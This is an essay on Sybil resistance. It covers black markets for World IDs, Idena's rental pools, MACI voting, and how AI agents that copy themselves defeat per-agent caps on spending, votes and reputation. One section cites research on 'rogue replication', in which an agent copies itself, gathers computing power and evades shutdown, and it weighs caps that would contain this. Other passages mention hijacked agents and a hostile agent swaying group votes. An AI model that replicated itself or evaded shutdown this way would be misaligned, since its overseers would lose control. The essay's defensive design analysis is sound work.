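Some people have sold their World IDs outright. In May 2023 a Chinese news site reported that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying IDs based on iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. According to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), the company acknowledged "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups, not counting any it had missed. In these cases, one person had looked into the Orb but the ID had gone to another person's phone.

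World changed its sign-up procedure and replaced its fixed QR codes with ones that change. It had already said that a seller could reclaim an ID by returning for another scan, which should make buyers wary, but it conceded that this would not fully prevent collusion. Later it tested a face check on the user's phone. The Defiant reported that people still seemed to be selling accounts, since Singapore was investigating seven people suspected of doing so. According to Biometric Update, World co-founder Alex Blania said that people could buy logins but could not claim tokens without another iris scan or a face match.

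A face check stops someone who has bought an identity and lost touch with the seller, but it does little against an organiser who pays the same person to show her face at every check.

A more recent allegation put the price far lower. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot, posted by the online investigator ZachXBT, of verified World accounts for sale at 50 cents. The screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them, and the low price might mean buyers could do little with them. Accounts tied to government documents are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* reports on a shop that advertised accounts for about $3.20 each, including some that had apparently passed China's national ID check.

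### When renting pays

Suppose a system pays each person r per period. An organiser pays w to rent one identity and has other costs of h, such as finding people and running the software. His profit per identity is

r − w − h,

so renting pays whenever w is less than r − h.

At Idena, the median reward was $14 per session. The table assumes that h is always $1, so the organiser can pay up to $13 and still break even. The least he can pay depends on what the other person knows about the reward. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage in Indonesia at $0.72 an hour, so someone there who knows nothing about the reward might accept 36 cents for half an hour.

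| Payment per person (r) | Rental price (w) | Organiser's profit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $14 | $12.00 | $1.00 |
| $14 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| $2 | $0.36 | $0.64 |
| $1 | $0.36 | −$0.36 |

Someone who knows about the $14 payment will ask for more, but she may still rent. Suppose she values the time and trouble of running the software and changing the tokens into cash at $3. She would clear $11 on her own, ignoring the test, which she has to take either way. The organiser can do these chores for $1, so he can offer her $12 and both of them gain a dollar. Making the software easier to use would remove her reason to rent, but lowering the payment would still leave him able to do the chores for $2 less than she can.

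If the account also comes with a vote worth v to the organiser, his profit is r + v − w − h. With v at $5 and w and h at $1 each, he earns $3 even if the system pays nothing.

### Smaller payments

If people will accept 36 cents, the system could pay no more than $1.36 per session without making renting profitable. Idena's rewards fell to around $2 at times, and the pools kept growing. A payment too small to attract an organiser in a poor country is also too small to provide much of a basic income, which was one of Idena's aims. Small payments work where they are only meant as thanks for taking part, but they don't help where the vote itself is valuable.

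Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (2026) says that a verified World ID unlocks recurring token payments where these are available, so people still have a reason to rent one. World once promoted its ID as a basis for universal basic income, but its latest business plan doesn't mention the idea, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*.

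### Keys that the holder can recover

If the original holder can always take her account back, a buyer risks losing it. Suppose he pays $30 for an account that earns him $13 a period after costs. He needs three periods to make a profit, and if the seller reclaims the account after one, he loses $17.

An organiser who rents accounts risks much less than one who buys them. If he pays a participant $1 after each session and she leaves, he loses her future earnings but almost none of his own money. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that organisers turned to renting people's time because Idena's deposits had made buying accounts unattractive.

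A holder can recover an identity only if the issuer can recognise her and cancel the old key, and if she knows that she has something to recover. Idena began showing warnings on the test screen in December 2020, but they had little effect. Participants occasionally broke away from pools. One organiser complained of theft after somebody, apparently a participant who had obtained the key, took the account's deposit and the pool's rewards.

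### Discounts for people who act together

Idena's rule of one vote per pool worked well against detectable pools. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. People who belonged to no pool had 89% of the votes and used them to replace the reward system with one in which rewards also depended on how many tokens an account had locked. Two of the three largest pool organisers closed their pools after this change or later ones.

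However, the discount depended on organisers declaring their pools, which they did to save money. Suppose a server costs $1 per session and an organiser has 500 accounts. By declaring them as one pool, he saves $499 and gives up 499 votes. If each vote is worth more than $1 to him, he does better by not declaring the pool. Idena's votes were apparently worth less than that to the organisers, but votes over a large treasury might be worth more.

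When groups don't declare themselves, the system has to infer them from behavior, as cluster matching does. This causes the same harm to honest people who happen to agree.

### Votes that leave no receipt

A briber wants proof that he got the vote he paid for. Charbonnet's *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* explains that on a public blockchain, anyone can look up how a voter voted, so the briber can easily get that proof. In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, Vitalik Buterin proposed MACI, a voting system designed to deny it to him.

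Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator, the only one who can read them. Suppose Bob offers Ann $10 to vote for candidate A. She first sends the coordinator a secret message that replaces her key with a new one. She then casts a vote for A with the old key and shows it to Bob. The coordinator ignores that vote because the old key is no longer valid, and Ann votes for candidate B with the new one. Bob sees a validly signed vote but can't tell whether it counted. If he pays 100 people $10 each and half of them do this, he pays $20 for each vote he gets.

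The coordinator publishes the result with a cryptographic proof that the count is correct, so he can't falsify it unnoticed. But he can tell Bob how everyone voted, so the system relies on him not to. A commenter on *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* also pointed out that if voters had to put down a deposit and publicly withdrew it with their original key, the withdrawal could show a briber that they had never changed keys.

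MACI also depends on each voter controlling her own key. If an organiser set up the account himself, he casts the vote and doesn't need a receipt.

### Keys locked in hardware

Secure hardware can restore the proof that MACI takes away. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs programs even the computer's owner can't alter or look inside. The processor can certify to outsiders which program is running. Ann can have such a program create her voting key and sign nothing except votes for A. Bob checks the certificate and pays her. She can't secretly change her key, because the program won't sign the message needed to change it, and she can't sign it herself without having seen the key.

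*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform that undermines the usual assumption that a single person or organisation controls each key. With tools like this, strangers can trade votes or the use of an account without having to trust each other.

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) defines and constructs a proposed answer, called a proof of complete knowledge. Before Ann can vote, she has to prove that she can use her key for anything she likes. Broadly, she shows that the key has at some point been outside any protected area, so she could have copied it. A secure chip can certify that it has revealed the key to her, or she can do a calculation with the key on specialised hardware that can't keep it hidden. Bob then has to assume that she has a copy and can still change her vote. Kelkar and colleagues built a prototype that supports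 both methods, but voters would need access to suitable hardware.

The proof shows that someone has full use of the key, but not that this is the person who passed the identity check. Idena's organisers held their participants' keys without any such lock, so a man with 500 accounts could have supplied 500 valid proofs. To exclude him, the system would have to make sure each person creates her key and votes out of his sight, as in a polling booth. That is hard to arrange when people vote on their own phones.

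## Caps on AI agents that can copy themselves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, such as sending messages, writing code or making payments, for a person or organisation called its principal. Anyone who has the agent's files can run a second copy. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify agents, points out that nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy from another. An operator can evade a cap on each agent by opening an account for each copy, just as a person can evade a cap on each user by opening many false accounts.

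### What copying changes

Someone who runs 1,000 false accounts by hand can cast 1,000 votes but can do only one person's work. With 1,000 copies of an AI agent, an operator also has 1,000 workers, which can all serve customers, compare prices or write reports at once. Many defences make newcomers earn their standing through work, which is hard to do by hand for many accounts, but the copies can do it themselves.

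Copies are also easier to organise than people. Idena's organisers had to find hundreds of participants, pay them, and stop them from taking the deposits. An operator can give every copy the same instructions and doesn't have to pay any of them a share of the proceeds. The copies won't always act alike, because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions, and an outsider may hijack one of them with a malicious message. Still, the operator has much less to fear from defectors than the head of a human ring does.

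Each copy needs computation, which the examples below assume costs $2 a day, though the real cost depends heavily on the model and the work. At that price, half an hour of a copy's time costs about 4 cents, while hiring someone in Indonesia for an Idena test might have cost 36 cents.

It is also hard to say how many agents one principal should have. Someone with 1,000 accounts on a social network is almost certainly misusing them, but a company may have a good reason to run 1,000 customer-service agents. The number of agents alone is therefore poor evidence of abuse.

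### A $100 daily spending cap

Suppose a marketplace lets each agent spend up to $100 a day. An operator who runs 1,000 copies of an agent with separate accounts can spend $100,000. Copying an agent doesn't copy its money, so he still has to find the $100,000, and he also pays $2,000 to run the copies. If he has the money, the cap adds 2% to his spending.

Whether that deters him depends on what he gains. If he makes 10 cents on every dollar he spends, perhaps by reselling scarce goods, each extra copy earns him $10 a day and costs $2. As with the concert tickets, the highest cap that would stop him is the cost of an extra identity divided by the gain per unit, which here is $2 divided by 0.10, or $20 a day. If running costs fell to 20 cents a day, the cap would have to fall to $2. It would also have to fall to $2 if one running copy could operate ten accounts in turn, because each account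 would need only a tenth of the copy's time.

A spending cap can also protect a principal from her own agent. If the cap is $100 a day and the agent malfunctions, she loses at most $100 a day. But if the agent can start copies of itself and each copy gets a new allowance, the cap no longer limits her total loss. If the number of agents doubled every hour, one agent would become 1,024 after ten hours, and together they would be allowed to spend $102,400 a day.

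To keep her protection, the principal needs one allowance that all the copies share, which a payment card can provide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. If 1,000 copies charged the same card, they would share its credit limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend hard limits on actions and resources, either for each agent or for a whole group working together, but only the group limit still caps the total when an agent copies itself.

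A spending cap on each agent can still hold when agents copy themselves, if the cap is lower than the cost of running an agent. Reid and colleagues discuss "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. If each copy may spend only $1 a day but needs $2 of computation, then n copies may spend n dollars a day but need 2n. The population can't pay for itself, however large it grows. With a $100 cap, one copy could pay to run fifty. But the lower cap works only if the copies have to buy their computation through the capped accounts. It doesn't stop copies that run on stolen computing power or whose operator pays for their computation separately.

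### Requests, votes, assets and reputation

The table shows what 1,000 copies do to five caps. The request limit is the token bucket described earlier.

| Cap on each agent | Total for 1,000 copies | What still limits the operator | Defence that carries over |
|---|---:|---|---|
| $100 of spending a day | $100,000 a day | His money and running costs | One allowance per principal |
| 380 requests in the first hour | 380,000 requests | The service's capacity and any price per request | Adding up each customer's use, or charging for each request |
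| One vote | 1,000 votes | Very little | One vote per verified person, or votes in proportion to stake |
| $1,000 of assets | $1 million | His money | Adding up each owner's holdings |
| A maximum voting weight of 1, earned by reputation | A weight of 1,000 | The work needed to earn it | Pooling each owner's record, or starting from trusted participants |

If a service charges for each request, an agent can't reduce its total bill by spreading requests across more accounts. At a tenth of a cent each, 380,000 requests cost $380, whether one account makes them or 1,000 do. Hash puzzles are less suitable because, as with web crawlers, the wait is a bigger problem for people than for software.

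A request limit can hold if all the copies use one credential and the service adds up their requests. *AI Identity* warns that an operator could run hundreds of copies under a single credential to inflate a vote or a reputation score. That works only if the system counts each copy separately. If it counts each credential once, the operator needs more credentials, which may cost almost nothing.

Running costs protect votes the least. If a copy takes one minute to read a question and answer it, 1,000 votes cost about $1.40. In a poll with 2,000 honest agents, that buys a third of the votes. The operator may not need the copies, because one program can vote under 1,000 names in turn. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, treats this as an open problem. A proof that someone is a unique person does not carry over to the agents she runs, and no current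 standard lets a system count AI voters as distinct.

Even an accurate count of agents would not limit how much one agent can sway the others. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which a single persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate and, with only one vote of its own, lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points by changing how the other agents voted.

Counting agents can also mislead on questions of fact. If 1,000 copies read the same faulty web page, their 1,000 answers are one piece of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) offers a theorem on why a system can't always determine from the answers alone whether to merge identical ones. Ten agents may report 20°C because they read ten thermometers that all showed 20°C, or because they all read the same thermometer. An operator can also turn one observation into ten reports that look different. The system needs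 information about where each report came from.

### Grants and starting budgets

A cap on assets is even cheaper to evade than a cap on spending, because an account can hold assets while its agent is switched off. The operator needs only the money to be held and pays no running costs. But copying does create wealth if the system gives every new agent some starting currency. With a grant of $10 each, 1,000 copies would collect $10,000.

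Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest a scheme that avoids this, in which personal agents use a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. Each user gets the same amount of currency, whatever agents she has. If everyone gets 100 credits, a user with 1,000 agents can give each of them a tenth of a credit, but she can't outbid a neighbor who gives all 100 to one agent.

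Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, though. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. They also note that the scheme assumes everyone takes part, so people without agents would need some other arrangement.

### Reputation that copies can earn

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, describes a protocol by which agents decide what to include in a shared knowledge base. Part of each agent's standing is a score of

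α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. An accepted contribution or a vote on the winning side adds one to α. A rejected contribution or a vote on the losing side adds one to β. An agent whose first eight contributions are all accepted therefore has a score of 9/10. The score affects its voting weight, and newcomers can't review other agents' work until they have a record.

The protocol limits each agent's weight, but 1,000 agents can together have 1,000 times that weight. The probation period would seriously hinder someone running 1,000 accounts by hand, who would have to write 8,000 good contributions. If copies of an agent write them instead and each contribution takes an hour, all 8,000 cost about $670.

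Once the copies can review, they can raise one another's scores. Suppose everyone starts with a score of 9/10, and the copies outvote 600 honest agents in eight decisions. The copies rise to 17/18, or 94%, and the honest agents fall to 9/18, or 50%, even if the honest agents were right every time.

Johnson's protocol has some protection against this. It combines the score with a second one that spreads outward from agents an administrator trusts, which gives it some of the asymmetry that Cheng and Friedman found necessary. It also keeps votes secret until every agent has committed to one. In simulations with 100 agents, this secrecy made decisions more accurate than any other component did. But secrecy works by stopping agents from following the crowd, and copies with the same instructions can agree without seeing one another's votes. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work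 and calls for registration costs that fall on operators.

### How far agents can outnumber their owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how many agents one person might register. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found over 1.5 million agents on it but could establish only about 17,000 human principals. That is about 88 agents per principal.

Reid and colleagues took this count from the researchers. It gives an average, so many owners may have had one agent while a few had thousands. If the researchers failed to identify some owners, the true ratio of agents to owners was lower. Reid and colleagues call the gap "some evidence of identity fabrication", but an owner may have wanted several agents and run them openly.

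Which explanation is right matters little for designing a cap. In a Moltbook poll with one vote per agent, an average owner would have had 88 votes and an owner with 15,000 agents would have had 1% of all votes, so the result would have been a poor measure of what the owners thought.

### An identifier for every agent

One proposal is to give every agent a verifiable identifier. Tomašev and colleagues recommend decentralised identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls with a cryptographic key and without a central registry. The simplest kind is derived directly from the key and needs no registration. They suggest it for disposable agents with temporary tasks, but it would work equally well for an attacker who wants to create 1,000 identities quickly.

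Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that such an identifier prevents impersonation. As long as nobody can forge signatures, an attacker without an agent's key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent. They note that an attacker can still create many valid identities of his own, and in their model the registration fee is almost his only cost.

They rely on that fee to limit the number of agents and expect it to make mass registration "prohibitively expensive", but they don't say how much it should be. In the marketplace example, each extra copy made a profit of $8 a day. If an agent lasts 30 days, the fee would have to be at least $240 to remove that profit, and an honest person with one agent would have to pay it too.

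Ramil and colleagues also record a fingerprint of each agent's model, but this can't show how many agents an operator has, because all copies of the same release have the same fingerprint, even when they belong to unrelated operators. A marketplace that treated matching fingerprints as one participant would merge all the customers who used the same model.

The protocol in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) adds evidence about behavior by having both agents sign a record of each interaction, which is supposed to make false histories hard to fabricate. However, an operator with two agents holds both keys and can sign a record of a deal that never took place. The protocol also penalizes most agents that have endorsements from fewer than three fields of work, and it looks for groups of agents with nearly the same endorsers. These rules make a false network harder to build, but copies can do genuine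 work in three fields. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how the protocol's thresholds would perform under attack.

### Why identifiers are still useful

Agent identifiers are still useful even though they are easy to create, because many of their uses don't require counting agents. If an agent orders 500 chairs and nobody pays, the seller needs to know which agent placed the order and who is responsible for it, regardless of how many other agents the buyer has.

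Ramil and colleagues link each agent to an owner through a signed record of what the agent may do and for how long. If Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 for 30 days, she can't later deny that it was hers, and she can cancel its authority early. But this doesn't cap Alice's total trading, because the system checks each agent's permission separately. She could give the same permission to 1,000 agents, and only the money in her wallet would limit them.

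An identifier can also discourage whitewashing if the record of misconduct follows the owner. *Trust Without Trusting* attaches violations to the owner's identifier, so an owner who deletes a misbehaving agent and registers another keeps the bad record. This works only if the owner's identifier is hard to replace. Ramil and colleagues let owners identify themselves with something as simple as an email address, so an owner who can get a new address can escape the record.

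Accountability has other gaps. If an attacker hijacks Alice's agent with a malicious message, every signature is still valid, and the record links the agent's actions to Alice. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can show who is liable but can't make anyone pay more than the collateral they have already locked up. Some agents may also have no identifier. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents that people run on their own machines.

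### Delegation from a verified person

To count participants, a system has to count the agents' principals rather than the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues propose giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to a principal in a way that others can check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's controller should prove she is a unique person before receiving a starting budget or a basic income. World introduced AgentKit in March 2026 to let people with a World ID delegate to agents.

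The nullifiers described earlier could enforce a shared cap on a principal's agents without revealing the principal's name. Every agent that Ann sent to a forum would show the same code, so the forum could give all her agents one vote or one $100 allowance between them. The forum would also learn that the agents had the same principal, which Ann might want to hide. If Moltbook had given each identifiable owner one vote, a poll would have had at most about 17,000 voters instead of 1.5 million.

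This approach has the same weakness as the credential it relies on. An operator who rents credentials from 1,000 people appears to be 1,000 principals, and software can now run all their accounts for him.

Agents also make it easier to use other people's limits without renting their credentials. Ann's agent can hire 20 agents that belong to other people and have each buy $100 of goods for her. Each purchase is within the limit of that agent's principal, but Ann gets all the goods. Nominees in the East India Company did much the same, but hiring agents this way may be an ordinary business transaction. *AI Identity* reports that when a user delegates directly to an agent, current tools can show a service who both are. If that agent passes the task to a second agent and the second to a third, no deployed protocol can prove who authorised the third.

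A limit per principal is also hard to apply to organisations. A limit of ten agents treats a freelancer and a bank with 50,000 employees alike. If every company counts as a separate principal, someone can register several companies to get more agents, much as a merchant could vote both in his own name and in his firm's at the Bank of the United States. A limit that rose with the number of employees would be fairer, but someone would have to verify that number.

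### Capping money or computation

A system can limit something that copies have to share instead of counting principals. For example, it can charge for every request or allocate votes by stake, though richer principals then get more.

A cap on computation limits how much work the copies can do, but it does little to limit how many identities they use. If a cloud provider allowed each customer $200 of computation a day, an operator could run 100 copies at $2 each. With a model that did the same work for 20 cents, the operator could run 1,000. The operator could also spread the copies among several providers or buy machines to run them on. The provider would have to keep lowering the cap as computation became cheaper, which would eventually restrict customers who run large jobs with a single agent.

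Limits on money and computation work better inside one organisation than in an open network, because an organisation can add up what its own agents use. Reid and colleagues recommend capping resources, total spending and the number of agents to contain an agent that starts copying itself. Nobody has the authority to impose such caps on everyone in an open network.

Even the organisation running a group of agents may not know what they are all doing, and it can't count copies towards a cap if it can't see them. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents but actively monitored or secured only 47% of them on average.

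### Deposits for each agent

As with deposits on accounts, the operator's main cost is the interest. At 5% a year, $100 deposits on 1,000 copies add about $14 a day to the $2,000 he already pays to run them.

Deposits are more useful for paying for damage. Suppose a marketplace lets each agent run up a debt of no more than $100 and requires a deposit of the same amount. The operator's 1,000 copies can then leave $100,000 of unpaid bills, but their deposits cover the full amount. Splitting gains him nothing because the deposits grow as fast as the possible losses, so the marketplace doesn't need to know who owns which agent.

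This works for an unpaid bill because the loss is easy to measure and prove. It is much harder to measure the harm from a manipulated vote or a dishonest review, or to show which of 1,000 agents should pay for it. For people who can't spare $100, the marketplace could offer a lower debt limit with a smaller deposit.

### Votes for copied minds

In all these cases, an agent uses a right that belongs to its principal. A harder problem would arise if some AI systems were minds with a claim to vote on their own behalf. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ask what happens to the rule of one vote per mind when minds can be copied.

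A digital mind that made 1,000 copies of itself could give its opinions 1,000 more votes. If each copy makes its own decisions, it is a separate entity rather than a false identity, so this isn't a Sybil attack. A proof of uniqueness wouldn't prevent the extra votes, because every copy could truthfully say that it had voted only once.

Society could restrict copying to protect the value of existing votes. But this would also limit the agents' reproduction, and most people would resent such a limit on their own. The usual reply is that humans reproduce slowly and children often disagree with their parents, whereas a copy starts out with all the original's opinions.

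A waiting period would make copying slower and more expensive. If a copy had to run for 18 years before it could vote, each extra vote would cost about $13,000 at $2 a day, and few groups could afford a million of them. Cheaper computation would lower that cost, though, and the rule would fail if a copy could spend most of the 18 years switched off. A delay also does little to stop people who plan ahead and care enough about the result, as the East India Company's holding period showed.

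Alternatively, the original and all its copies could share one vote. With 1,000 copies, each would have 1/1,001 of a vote, so copying would gain them nothing. This seems fair on the day the copies are made, when they agree about everything, but much less fair 20 years later, when they have had different jobs and friends and may disagree as much as siblings do. Someone could also weaken an opponent's vote by copying the opponent without its consent.

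Copies could share one vote at first and receive separate votes as they became less alike. Somebody would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as two voters. Copies that still agreed about politics would have a reason to exaggerate their other differences to get separate votes.
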